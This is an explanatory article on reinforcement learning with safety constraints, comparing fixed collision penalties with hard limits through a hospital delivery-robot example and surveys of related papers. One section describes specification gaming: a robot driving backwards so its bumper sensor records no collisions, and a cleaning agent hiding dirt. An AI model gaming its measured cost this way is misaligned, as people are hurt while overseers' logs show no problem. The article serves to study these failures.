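# Goals with Safety Constraints: How Limits Differ from Penalties in Reinforcement Learning

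## Goals, rewards and costs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models. The designer supplies the score rather than instructions for each situation. Training then searches for behaviour that raises the score, even if that behaviour harms something the score leaves out.

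This matters most when the program acts around people or expensive equipment. A delivery robot scored only on speed will learn to take the fast route, even if it sometimes runs into someone there. A designer who wants fewer collisions can subtract points for each one, or leave the score alone and set a limit on collisions, so that a way of behaving must stay within the limit before its score counts. These two methods produce the same behaviour in some tasks but not in others, and explaining why requires a few terms.

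### States, actions and rewards

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of the situation at that moment, and picks an action. For a robot that carries medicines through a hospital, the state might include its position and the positions of people nearby, and an action might be a move of one metre in some direction. The environment then changes to a new state, often partly by chance. The same move may leave the robot on clear floor one day and against a trolley the next. When the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

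The policy is the rule for choosing actions, and learning means changing this rule. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s.

After each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with less weight on the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), it keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on for ever, and it favours policies that reach their goal early. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Setting γ to 1 removes discounting, which is reasonable when the task has a definite end.

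Because of chance, the same policy can earn different returns on different days. The value function, V(s), gives the average return that a policy earns from state s onward. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and stands four clear steps from the pharmacy. Its state has a value of −4, which is the −1 for the next step plus the −3 that the next state is worth. Many learning methods use this link between neighbouring states. The agent takes a step, then shifts its estimate for the old state a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and its estimate for the new state. Over many trips, information about the destination spreads backwards along the route. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely.

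People disagree about whether one number per step can express everything a designer wants. The reward hypothesis, which Murphy quotes from Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Murphy leaves the question open because the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". If the hypothesis covers safety too, a designer needs no separate limit on collisions, only the right deduction for each. Yet when Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's story of an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory, he blames a user who forgot to specify constraints, such as not killing people. We cannot tell from the story whether a large enough deduction would have worked just as well.

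### A policy that takes the goal as an input

A hospital robot has many destinations, and training a separate policy for each would repeat most of the learning. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), takes the goal g as an input along with the state s, so one policy can serve many goals. The goal can be a complete state or only part of one. For example, the robot's goal could be the position of a delivery hatch, without specifying which way the robot should face.

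The reward then has to depend on the goal as well. In the usual choice the agent receives 0 at the goal and −1 for every step elsewhere. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, a method for training robot arms, use the standard form:

r = 0 if the distance between the position reached and the goal is at most ε, and −1 otherwise

where ε is a small tolerance. Researchers call such a reward sparse, because it is the same number almost everywhere. The best policy under it is the one that arrives in the fewest steps on average. Some authors, Murphy among them, write the reward as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, that version makes a route of 20 steps exactly as good as one of 2,000, so the choice is more than a matter of taste. Authors also differ on whether the arriving step itself earns 0 or −1, which shifts the return of every successful trip by one point and changes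 no ranking between routes.

A sparse reward is attractive because the designer only has to recognise success. The alternative, reward shaping, adds terms that guide the agent while it learns, which can be laborious. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which researchers needed five fairly complicated terms, each carefully weighted, to teach a robot to stack one brick on another. With a sparse reward, however, the agent learns almost nothing until it succeeds by accident. In a toy problem from the same paper, the agent flips one bit per step in a row of n bits and receives a reward of −1 for each step until the row matches a target. Once n exceeds about 40, a standard algorithm will in practice never receive any other reward.

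Hindsight relabelling gets round this by reusing a recorded attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to a hockey player who misses the net on the right: the shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, and that is worth knowing. The algorithm stores each step of an attempt with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the attempt did reach, and recomputes the reward to match. The swap is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent picks and has no influence on how the environment responds to them. (For the same reason, a collision in the recording is still a collision under the new goal.)

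On the bit-flipping problem, a standard learning algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, relabelling worked better with the sparse reward than with the shaped rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from a reward that includes almost nothing except the goal. However, none of these rewards had a term for what the arm might hit, so the results are not evidence about safety.

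### Cost as a second signal

A cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that records unsafe states or actions. For the hospital robot, the cost can be 1 on any step with a collision and 0 on every other step. The undiscounted sum of costs over a trip is then the number of collisions, and its average under a given policy is the expected number per trip.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) gives costs the same mathematical form as rewards. A cost function assigns a number to each transition, and a policy has an expected total cost just as it has an expected return. Each cost has its own limit, and a policy is admissible only if its expected total cost stays within that limit. The agent can therefore assign two values to the same state. At the entrance to a busy corridor, the robot might expect to lose another 10 points and have 0.05 collisions before it arrives, and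 the definitions include no rate for converting collisions into points.

The word "cost" here covers only what is unsafe. In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering physical systems, it has a broader meaning. There it usually means the quantity that a controller minimises, which is the reward with its sign reversed and can include distance, fuel and time.

Achiam and colleagues argue for keeping the two signals apart mostly on grounds of convenience. They suggest that for many applications, it is easier to state a reward and some constraints than to get the whole behaviour out of the reward. Their main example is machines that work near people. They also worry about harm during learning. An industrial arm that is free to try anything while it learns to assemble a new product could damage itself or the plant, or injure someone, long before it has a good policy. A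 limit that applies only to the finished policy would not prevent this, so they designed their algorithm to make every intermediate policy satisfy the limits, or nearly satisfy them, as well. Convenience is a fairly weak reason to prefer limits over deductions, because it leaves open whether a patient designer could find a deduction that has the same effect.

The ideas behind goals with safety constraints come from three lines of work. The oldest is control theory, which studies reach-avoid problems. Solving one means using a model of a machine to find the states from which a controller can bring it into a goal set without entering an unsafe set on the way. In the basic version, the answer for each state is yes or no, and there is no score to trade against safety. The second line of work, on constrained Markov decision processes, combines a score with limits on expected costs. Its standard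 reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Linear programming can solve small problems of this kind exactly when the model is known, but Achiam and colleagues wrote in 2017 that methods for complex robots were still lacking. The third, goal-conditioned learning with neural networks, took its present form in 2015, when Tom Schaul and colleagues trained value functions that take a goal as an input.

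### A delivery robot with two routes

A hospital delivery robot illustrates the choice between deductions and limits. The robot delivers to the pharmacy and the laboratory, and it loses 1 point per step until it arrives. It can reach each destination through a corridor that people also use, or by a detour on which it never meets anyone. The corridor takes 10 steps to either destination and carries a 5% chance of one collision. The detour takes 20 steps to the pharmacy and 110 to the laboratory. A collision does not end or lengthen the trip, and there is no discounting.

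| Destination | Route | Steps | Return without any deduction | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Corridor | 10 | −10 | 0.05 |
| Pharmacy | Detour | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Laboratory | Corridor | 10 | −10 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory | Detour | 110 | −110 | 0 |

Without discounting, points and collisions count the same whenever they occur. With γ at 0.99, the 110 points the robot loses on the laboratory detour would shrink to about 67. If the designer discounted costs in the same way, a collision after 100 steps would count only 0.37 times as much as one at the start, though it does just as much harm.

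Judged by reward alone, the corridor is the better route to both destinations. The detour avoids an average of one collision in every 20 trips to either destination, but it adds 10 steps to the pharmacy trip and 100 steps to the laboratory trip. A single goal-conditioned policy has to handle both trips.

The designer can either subtract points for collisions or limit them. A fixed penalty subtracts a constant amount from the reward for each collision, and the designer chooses that amount before training. To choose it well, the designer needs to know how many extra steps avoiding a collision is worth. To set a limit, the designer decides how many collisions per trip are acceptable, regardless of what the robot could gain by having more. This allowance is called the budget, and a budget of zero allows no collisions. People who run hospitals may well find the limit easier to choose and defend,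 although the robot must then keep to it even on errands where doing so greatly reduces its reward.

*Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (Bing, Mavrichev and colleagues, 2023) uses both a penalty and constraints to keep a robot arm away from obstacles. When Bing and colleagues trained the arm with a sparse goal reward, it reached its targets but collided with obstacles on the way. They therefore added a fixed penalty for collisions, a constant η below −1 whose size they had to choose by hand, while the goal still earned 0 and every other step −1. The learned policy only proposes intermediate goals, and a separate controller moves the arm towards them. The controller uses a model of the system to predict the motion a short way ahead and searches for forces that bring the arm closer to the goal, treating the obstacles as constraints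 on where the arm may go. Bing and colleagues also include a variable that softens these constraints, with a weighted penalty on its use, so the controller can in principle give up some clearance.

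## Writing a task as a goal plus a safety constraint

A designer who has chosen a limit for the hospital robot must still decide what the limit applies to and what the robot should maximise within it. The usual way to write down these choices is a goal-conditioned constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a goal, a cost and a budget to an ordinary Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) defines one for agents that must reach a region of space. The table adapts its elements to the hospital.

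| Element | Symbol | For the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | Its position and speed, and the positions of people nearby |
| Goals | G | The pharmacy hatch or the laboratory hatch, each with a small tolerance |
| Actions | A | Move one metre in some direction, or wait |
| Transitions | P | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action |
| Reward | R | −1 for every step until it arrives |
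| Cost | C | 1 on a step with a collision, 0 on any other step |
| Budget | d | The expected number of collisions allowed per trip |
| Start | μ | The docking station |
| Time limit | T | 200 steps |

For each goal, the problem is then:

maximise E[R₀ + R₁ + …] subject to E[C₀ + C₁ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over trips under a given policy. With d at 0, the best admissible policy takes the detour to both destinations. With d at 0.05, it takes the corridor to both.

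Quessy and colleagues limit the probability that a trip includes any violation, rather than the expected number of violations. The two limits agree for the robot because no trip has more than one collision, but they differ when a trip can have several. If one trip in 100 had five collisions and the rest had none, the expected number per trip would be 0.05, but the probability of any collision would be only 0.01.

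A problem called a "constrained goal-conditioned MDP" does not always limit the policy's behavior. Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, define one whose constraints are physical conditions, for example that solid objects do not overlap. They use these conditions to pick starting states and goals for training, but the constraints do not limit what the policy does in between.

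### The goal as reward, safety as a constraint

The formula above rewards arrival and limits harm. It ranks admissible policies by speed and rules out any policy that exceeds the collision budget, however fast it is. However, it cannot require the robot to arrive. A robot that never leaves its dock meets every budget and only loses points. Suppose the hospital cuts the time limit from 200 steps to 100. The laboratory detour takes 110 steps, so with a budget of zero every admissible policy now scores −100, and staying on the dock is as good as any of the others.

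Quessy and colleagues saw a similar outcome in training, though for a different reason. Their agent had to steer a point around a block, and it learned from demonstrations which states it could treat as safe. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it often missed the goal, and the set of states it treated as safe shrank. Eventually it stayed near the start because it expected every move to be unsafe, even though it had a goal reward throughout. When they deleted recent low-scoring attempts from the training data, 25 demonstrations were enough. They describe this as adding an optimism bias.

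### Goal and safety as constraints, energy as the objective

A designer can also make arrival compulsory. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, study the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem, a reach-avoid problem in which the agent should also use as little as possible of some third quantity, usually energy. (That quantity is the "cost" in the name, in the control-theory sense of the word.) In symbols:

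minimise the energy used from step 0 to step T − 1
subject to s_T being in the goal set, and s₀, …, s_T all being outside the unsafe set

Here T is the step at which the agent first arrives, so it depends on the policy. Suppose the hospital robot uses 3 units of energy per step at full speed and 1 unit at half speed. The pharmacy detour then takes 20 steps and 60 units at full speed, or 40 steps and 40 units at half speed. A reward of −1 per step favours full speed, while the reach-avoid problem favours half speed because it uses less energy. The designer doesn't have to specify how much energy an arrival is worth.

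So and colleagues argue that neither a weighted sum nor a limit on energy can reliably replace this formulation. In their example, an agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A, it can reach one goal using 10 units of energy or another using 20. From B, it can reach a goal using 30 units or give up using none. The right policy takes the 10-unit goal from A and the only goal from B, using 20 units on average. They assign a reward of 10 to the 10-unit goal and 20 to each of the others, and subtract w times the energy used. No single weight produces the right policy, because the agent prefers the 10-unit goal from A only if w is at least 1, and tries to reach the goal from B only if w is at most 2/3.

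Limiting average energy to 20 fails as well. The agent maximises its reward by taking the expensive goal from A and giving up a third of the time at B, for an average of 16.7, while the right policy earns 15. (The paper gives 23.3, apparently because it leaves out a factor of one half, but the ranking is the same.)

The example is less damaging to weighted sums than it looks, because it depends on giving a smaller reward for the goal that takes less energy. If every goal gives a reward of 20, any positive weight up to 2/3 produces the right policy. Other rewards would work, as So and colleagues concede, but they say that finding them requires knowing the best policy in advance. In this case the designer only has to give every goal the same reward and make it large enough for the hardest start. Even with equal rewards, a limit on average energy still causes problems. If the limit is below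 20 units, the agent must sometimes give up at B, and if it is above 20, nothing stops the agent from wasting energy at A.

They also found broader support in experiments. They trained a standard algorithm with 75 combinations of goal reward, penalty for being away from the goal, and weight on energy. Their own algorithm, RC-PPO, beat the best trade-offs among these. But this comparison also reflects how well each algorithm trains, so it can't isolate the effect of the formulation.

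The reach-avoid formulation is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. So and colleagues assume that each action has one certain outcome, but the corridor has a 5% chance of a collision. Read strictly, the constraint rules out any route where a collision is possible, and the requirement to arrive rules out any route with a lift that might break down. Treating both requirements as absolute also leaves no way to rank policies that fail. In RC-PPO, two policies that never reach the goal can receive the same value even if only one is unsafe.

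### Every requirement as a constraint

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, go further and set the reward to zero. For the hospital robot, the whole task might become:

P(robot is at the hatch at step 30) ≥ 0.99
E[number of collisions] ≤ 0

The pharmacy detour passes both tests. So does a slower policy that arrives at step 30, because the problem doesn't rank admissible policies. For the laboratory, no policy passes, since the detour is too long and the corridor has collisions. A designer who wants speed has to guess a deadline that is tight but possible.

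The benefit is that every number has a physical meaning. Ishihara and colleagues trained a six-legged robot on wheels to stand up from a random pose. At the last step, each leg had to be within 0.001 radians and 0.001 metres of its target, and the body had to be level. The robot also had to avoid falling, keep its body off the floor and swing its hips no faster than 2 radians per second. The trained policy succeeded in simulation, while policies trained on five hand-designed rewards did not reach the upright pose. It then worked on the physical robot without further training. Ishihara and colleagues tried only five rewards, and they do not claim that no reward would work. The method also still uses weights between requirements, but training adjusts them automatically. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls while the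 policy satisfies it with room to spare.

They call one of their templates an episode probability constraint, but its formula limits the share of steps on which an event happens, with later steps counting for less. On a 10-step corridor trip with a 5% chance of one collision, that share averages about 0.5%. A designer who sets the limit at 1% might therefore expect a collision on at most one trip in 100 but get one in 20. The problem disappears with a limit of zero, which Ishihara and colleagues use for falls and floor contact.

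### Reaching a goal once and staying safe throughout

The standing robot's pose has to be right at one moment, while its body has to stay off the floor the whole time. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such differences. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use it to specify robot tasks with several stages. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators that refer to the future, including "always", "eventually" and "until". Three similar-sounding instructions for the delivery robot come out differently:

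- **safe until goal:** the robot reaches the hatch and has no collision before it gets there.
- **always safe, and eventually goal:** the robot reaches the hatch and never has a collision, before or after.
- **always safe, and eventually always goal:** the robot also stays at the hatch once it has arrived, perhaps so that a nurse can unload it.

A robot that delivers its medicines and then hits someone while turning to leave satisfies only "safe until goal". In the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem, the safety constraint also ends at arrival. In the goal-conditioned CMDP, the collision counts only if the designer keeps adding up costs after delivery instead of ending the trip there.

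Manganaris and colleagues rely on a general result that every temporal-logic requirement combines a safety part, something that must never happen, with a liveness part, something that must eventually happen. The safety part can be translated into a cost. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the total cost of an episode is zero exactly when no state in it violates the condition. Since costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if every episode costs zero, so "always safe" amounts to a budget of zero. The liveness part can't be translated this way, because a robot that has not arrived yet might still do so, and its failure is observable only if there is a deadline.

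Some safety conditions apply only during part of an errand. The robot might have to avoid the lifts while carrying blood samples but not on the way back. An ordinary cost function depends on the current state and action, so it can express this only if the state includes the current stage. Manganaris and colleagues add this stage information automatically from the temporal-logic formula and attach the relevant condition to each stage.

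They also replace the sum of costs with the lowest safety value over the trip, where the value is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. They reason that strict safety depends only on whether a trip ever becomes unsafe, and that this is easier to learn than a long sum. Their formula requires the average of this minimum to exceed a limit, normally zero. When chance plays a part, this is much weaker than requiring every trip to be safe. If a safe trip scores +1 and a trip with a collision scores −1, the corridor averages 0.9, well above the limit.

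### When the stated cost misses the harm

All of these formulations assume that the cost function measures the harm, and I expect this assumption to fail first in practice.

 That is where a designer can satisfy every formula above and still hurt people.

Suppose the hospital counts collisions with a contact sensor on the robot's front bumper and sets the budget to zero. The robot can drive down the corridor backwards. It still hits someone on 5% of trips, but the sensor doesn't register the collisions. This policy has a return of −10 and a recorded cost of 0, which beats the pharmacy detour's return of −20, so it is the best admissible policy for the problem as stated. Without the constraint, reversing would have no advantage. Someone reading the training logs wouldn't see a problem either, because the recorded cost stays at zero.

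A cleaning agent in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) could raise its score without cleaning, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. The remedy was a cost of 1 for every step on which the agent covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the last step. This addresses the two tricks that the designers had foreseen, but any third trick would have a cost of zero. (The weight on this cost is also fixed before training, so despite the title the method is a fixed penalty.)

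Even a cost that measures harm correctly can fail to influence the policy. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example with a budget of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The policy learns from a model's predictions of cost, and the model predicts the same cost for both actions. Real collisions keep raising the Lagrange multiplier, but both actions receive the same penalty, so the unsafe action still looks better. The multiplier grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe. This failure is easier to notice than the bumper sensor's, because an engineer would see the multiplier growing.

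Human feedback can help the cost cover more kinds of harm. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm infers which states made them unsafe. A harmless state that shares a stretch with a harmful one gets conflicting labels, so the inferred cost tends to be too high. In theory, it is an upper bound on the true cost, which is the safer direction for an error. But the "true" cost here reflects the evaluator's judgement, so any harm the evaluator overlooks still counts as zero.

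### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning tries to infer a constraint from the behavior of an expert who already acts safely. Suppose a porter always steers the robot to the pharmacy by the 20-step detour. If we know that the porter wants to arrive quickly, a constraint on the corridor would explain why the porter gives up 10 points by taking the detour.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps. The first step trains a policy to maximise the known reward under the current guess at the constraint. The second trains a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the next guess. At first the guess forbids nothing, so the learner takes the corridor. The porter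 never does, so the classifier marks the corridor as unsafe.

An expert may avoid a place for reasons other than safety. The porter may never enter the linen room because no delivery goes there. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) therefore treats the safety of undemonstrated behaviour as uncertain. Its method keeps the average estimated value of such behaviour below that of demonstrated behaviour, without classifying all of it as unsafe.

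The classifier may also mark states that lead unavoidably to failure. For example, a robot moving at full speed one metre from a person, when it needs two metres to stop, has not hit anyone yet but will. In control theory, the backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves. The remaining states, from which the robot can still avoid failure for ever, form the viability kernel. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube and not just the failures.

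Qadri and colleagues argue that a policy avoids failure exactly when it avoids the tube, because entering the tube leads to failure and the tube contains every failure. Nobody can therefore tell from safe demonstrations which of the two sets the expert had in mind. They then consider an expert who visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, and a learner who at first visits every state. A perfect classifier compares how often each of them visits a state, and the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's is infinite exactly on the tube. Real experts do not cover the safe region so thoroughly, although combining demonstrations from many tasks helps.

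The experiment used about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version of the car could change speed and direction sharply, and the other had less than half as much control. For both, the inferred constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver computed, and it was larger for the less agile car. For the agile car, the tube and the obstacle nearly coincide, which may explain why earlier researchers thought they were recovering the obstacle itself.

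The difference matters when someone moves the constraint to another machine. If the porter demonstrated with a heavy robot that needs two metres to stop, a light robot that stops in half a metre will stay farther away than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues also expect some excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one. This seems to contradict their own argument, because the sluggish machine's tube contains the moderately agile machine's tube, and the sluggish machine has to stay out of its own tube anyway.

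Another drawback of safe demonstrations is that they include no examples of what to avoid. Earlier methods filled the gap with recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a model to generate the missing examples instead. Its method, CF-KKT, learns from the demonstrations how the machine moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the results. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert did. If the expert was optimal, each of these must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations that hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, if the expert could gain more reward by moving further in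 some direction but does not, a constraint must be preventing it.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is perfect. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on possibly unsafe recordings, reached 0.425. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the CF-KKT constraint spent 34.6% to 96.8% fewer steps in violation than those trained with ICSDICE. On one task, the average fell from 82 steps in 1,000 to 15, which would still exceed a budget of zero. Even with the true map, a planner violated the constraint on 2% to 6% of steps in three of the mazes, because the controller that followed the plan cut across corners.

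CF-KKT needs a known reward, a nearly optimal expert and a model that stays accurate slightly beyond the demonstrations. A simpler variant that Zhang and colleagues used to locate a single boundary shows how much the expert matters. It estimated the boundary at −2.98 in one task where the true value was −3, but at −2.05 in another, where the demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well. No method of this kind can recover a constraint that the expert did not obey. If the porter often parks the robot in front of a fire door, the demonstrations count as evidence that parking there is safe.

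## How a penalty differs from a constraint

A fixed penalty converts collisions into points. If the designer subtracts p points for each collision, the hospital robot maximises:

E[return without the deduction] − p × E[number of collisions]

The corridor route to either destination now scores −10 − 0.05p, while the pharmacy detour still scores −20 and the laboratory detour −110. The pharmacy detour becomes the better route when 0.05p is more than 10, which happens when p is above 200. The laboratory detour adds 100 steps instead of 10, so p must be above 2,000 for that detour to be better.

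| Penalty per collision | Corridor, either destination | Pharmacy detour | Laboratory detour | Best routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −15 | −20 | −110 | Corridor to both |
| 500 | −35 | −20 | −110 | Detour to the pharmacy, corridor to the laboratory |
| 3,000 | −160 | −20 | −110 | Detour to both |

With a penalty of 500, the robot never meets anyone on the way to the pharmacy, but it has a collision on one in 20 trips to the laboratory. This results from the size of the penalty, not from a failure in training. The penalty makes one collision as bad as 500 steps of delay, and the detour to the laboratory adds 2,000 steps for each collision it prevents.

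More generally, the robot takes the corridor whenever the risk of a collision is below the number of extra steps on the detour divided by p. With p at 500, it accepts a risk of up to 2% on pharmacy trips and up to 20% on laboratory trips. The 20% figure comes from the length of the detour, not from a decision by the designer. It would double if building work made the detour 100 steps longer, or if the designer deducted 2 points per step instead of 1 to make the robot hurry and forgot to raise the penalty to match.

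A penalty therefore fixes how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid one collision, and the number of collisions varies from errand to errand. A constraint instead fixes the number of collisions, however many extra steps that requires. With a budget of zero, the robot takes 200 extra steps per collision avoided on pharmacy trips and 2,000 on laboratory trips, and it would take 20,000 if the laboratory detour were 1,010 steps long. Whether that is sensible depends on what a collision does to the person in the corridor.

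Designers of driving rewards have set some surprisingly low prices. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did a similar calculation for nine published reward functions. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest would accept a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

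Such leniency is practical because the agent drives badly early in training, and a realistic penalty can teach it that not moving is best. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. This still requires a proper value, and according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), designers set the basic collision penalty in driving research by hand. Some designs make the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact or on the damage, which at least gives a reason for penalizing some crashes more than others.

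### Why a penalty is not reward shaping in the strict sense

People often use "reward shaping" for any term that a designer adds to the reward, including collision penalties. In the strict sense, it covers only terms that leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which terms have this property. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from state s to state s′ adds:

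F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting and the potential of a state is minus the number of steps left to the pharmacy by the shortest route. It is −10 at the dock and 0 at the hatch. The robot gains a point for each step that brings it closer and loses one for each step that takes it further away. When we add up these points over a trip, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one, which is 10 points on every route from the dock to the hatch. The corridor now scores 0 and the detour −10, so the gap is still 10 points. The robot may learn faster because it gets feedback at every step, but the best route stays the same.

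A collision penalty is supposed to change which policy is best, but it can't do that if we write it as a potential. If the potential is 500 points lower in every state where the robot is touching someone, the robot loses 500 points on contact and gets them back when it moves away. The total is zero, so the robot keeps using the corridor. A penalty of 100 without the refund would also leave the robot in the corridor, but only because it is too small to make another route better.

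Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added term can change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. A common mistake is to reward progress without penalising retreat, so that an agent can collect points forever by moving in circles.

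Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly rewarded some habit of good driving as well as the results of good driving. They looked closely at eight of these, and none kept the added terms separate from the true reward or discussed whether those terms changed the best policy. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. A designer who adds such a term to help the car learn may make it less safe.

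### The argument against fixed penalties

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that designers should not train neural networks with fixed penalties for requirements they consider non-negotiable. It argues that the right penalty weight may not exist, that finding it takes many training runs, and that a weight makes it easy to relax the requirement unnoticed.

A suitable weight exists when the problem is convex, which roughly means that performance and the constrained quantity trade off smoothly, with diminishing returns. Problems involving neural networks are rarely convex. Ramirez and colleagues present a small counterexample, built from a cosine and a sine, in which every weight leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or has far worse performance than the limit requires.

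But the counterexample shows only that penalties can fail in this way. For the hospital robot, any penalty above 2,000 gives the same routes as a budget of zero. It is hard to tell whether a penalty can work for a given problem because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, checking would mean solving the constrained problem first. Their alternative adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. On the counterexample, the plain version of this method oscillates or gets stuck, and it finds the answer only when they damp the adjustments.

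The hospital example illustrates their point about relaxed requirements. Suppose the penalty is 3,000 and an engineer lowers it to 1,500 because deliveries are slow. The change sends every laboratory trip down the corridor, even though it looks like routine tuning. To get the same result with a constraint, the engineer would have to raise the budget from 0 to 0.05 collisions per trip, and a hospital manager could read that number and object. The driving papers suggest that the risk a penalty allows is hard to see in practice. Knox and colleagues examined ten of them in detail, and only one fully described its reward, discounting, time step and conditions for ending a drive. They got the missing details by writing to the authors, and had to calculate the tolerated crash rates themselves.

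However, a designer who uses a penalty can still publish a limit. The hospital could train with a penalty of 3,000 and refuse to deploy any robot that has a collision in testing. Ramirez and colleagues accept that the level a penalty produces can be measured, but they object that there is no stated level to compare it with. The hospital's acceptance test would provide one. I therefore think their argument is stronger as advice about writing down requirements than as advice about training algorithms.

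They also accept that some quantities should not have a hard limit. If a designer wants less of something but has no clear threshold in mind, a penalty describes the problem better, because a constraint would impose an arbitrary threshold. The hospital might want the robot to make less noise, for example, without regarding any particular volume as unacceptable. Collisions are harder to classify. If the robot is light and slow and a collision is a bump against a trolley, it may be reasonable to treat a collision as equivalent to 500 steps of delay, and a limit of zero collisions wastes 100 steps on every laboratory trip. If a collision can break a patient's hip, the hospital will probably want a limit. The choice between the two methods depends on the hospital's judgement of how serious a collision is, which optimisation theory cannot settle.

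### How hard is it to find the right weight?

Experiments can test only the claim about tuning. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a weight has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the units of the reward and the cost. Its effect is hard to predict, the same weight may not work for another task, and a designer with several requirements has to choose all the weights together. A limit is in the units of the quantity it limits, so the designer can choose it before training.

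In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They first tried a very small penalty weight, which left 84.5% of the connections active, and a large one, which left 25.3%. They then repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to the target from either side. They needed seven training runs in total to come within one percentage point of 50%.

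This exaggerates the difficulty. The limit was "at most 50%", and the second run already met it. Ramirez and colleagues say that going too far below the limit reduces performance, but all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training examples correctly, including the one with the fewest connections. The five extra runs brought the network closer to the limit but did not noticeably improve its accuracy on those examples.

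Their second experiment is a better test because overshooting the constraint clearly reduces accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to separate 400 points on a plane, split evenly between two classes. Without the constraint, it was right 99.75% of the time. The constraint required the average predicted probability of the first class to be at least 70%. Since only half of the points belong to that class, the classifier has to give up some accuracy to comply.

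They then tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalty weights in one set of runs and as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier in the other. The step size controls how fast the multiplier changes during training.

| | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| What the 20 numbers set | The weight | The step size |
| Runs that came within one point of 70% | 0 | 15 |
| Average probability in the closest run that met the limit | 75% | 70% |
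| Accuracy at that level | 74% | 84% |

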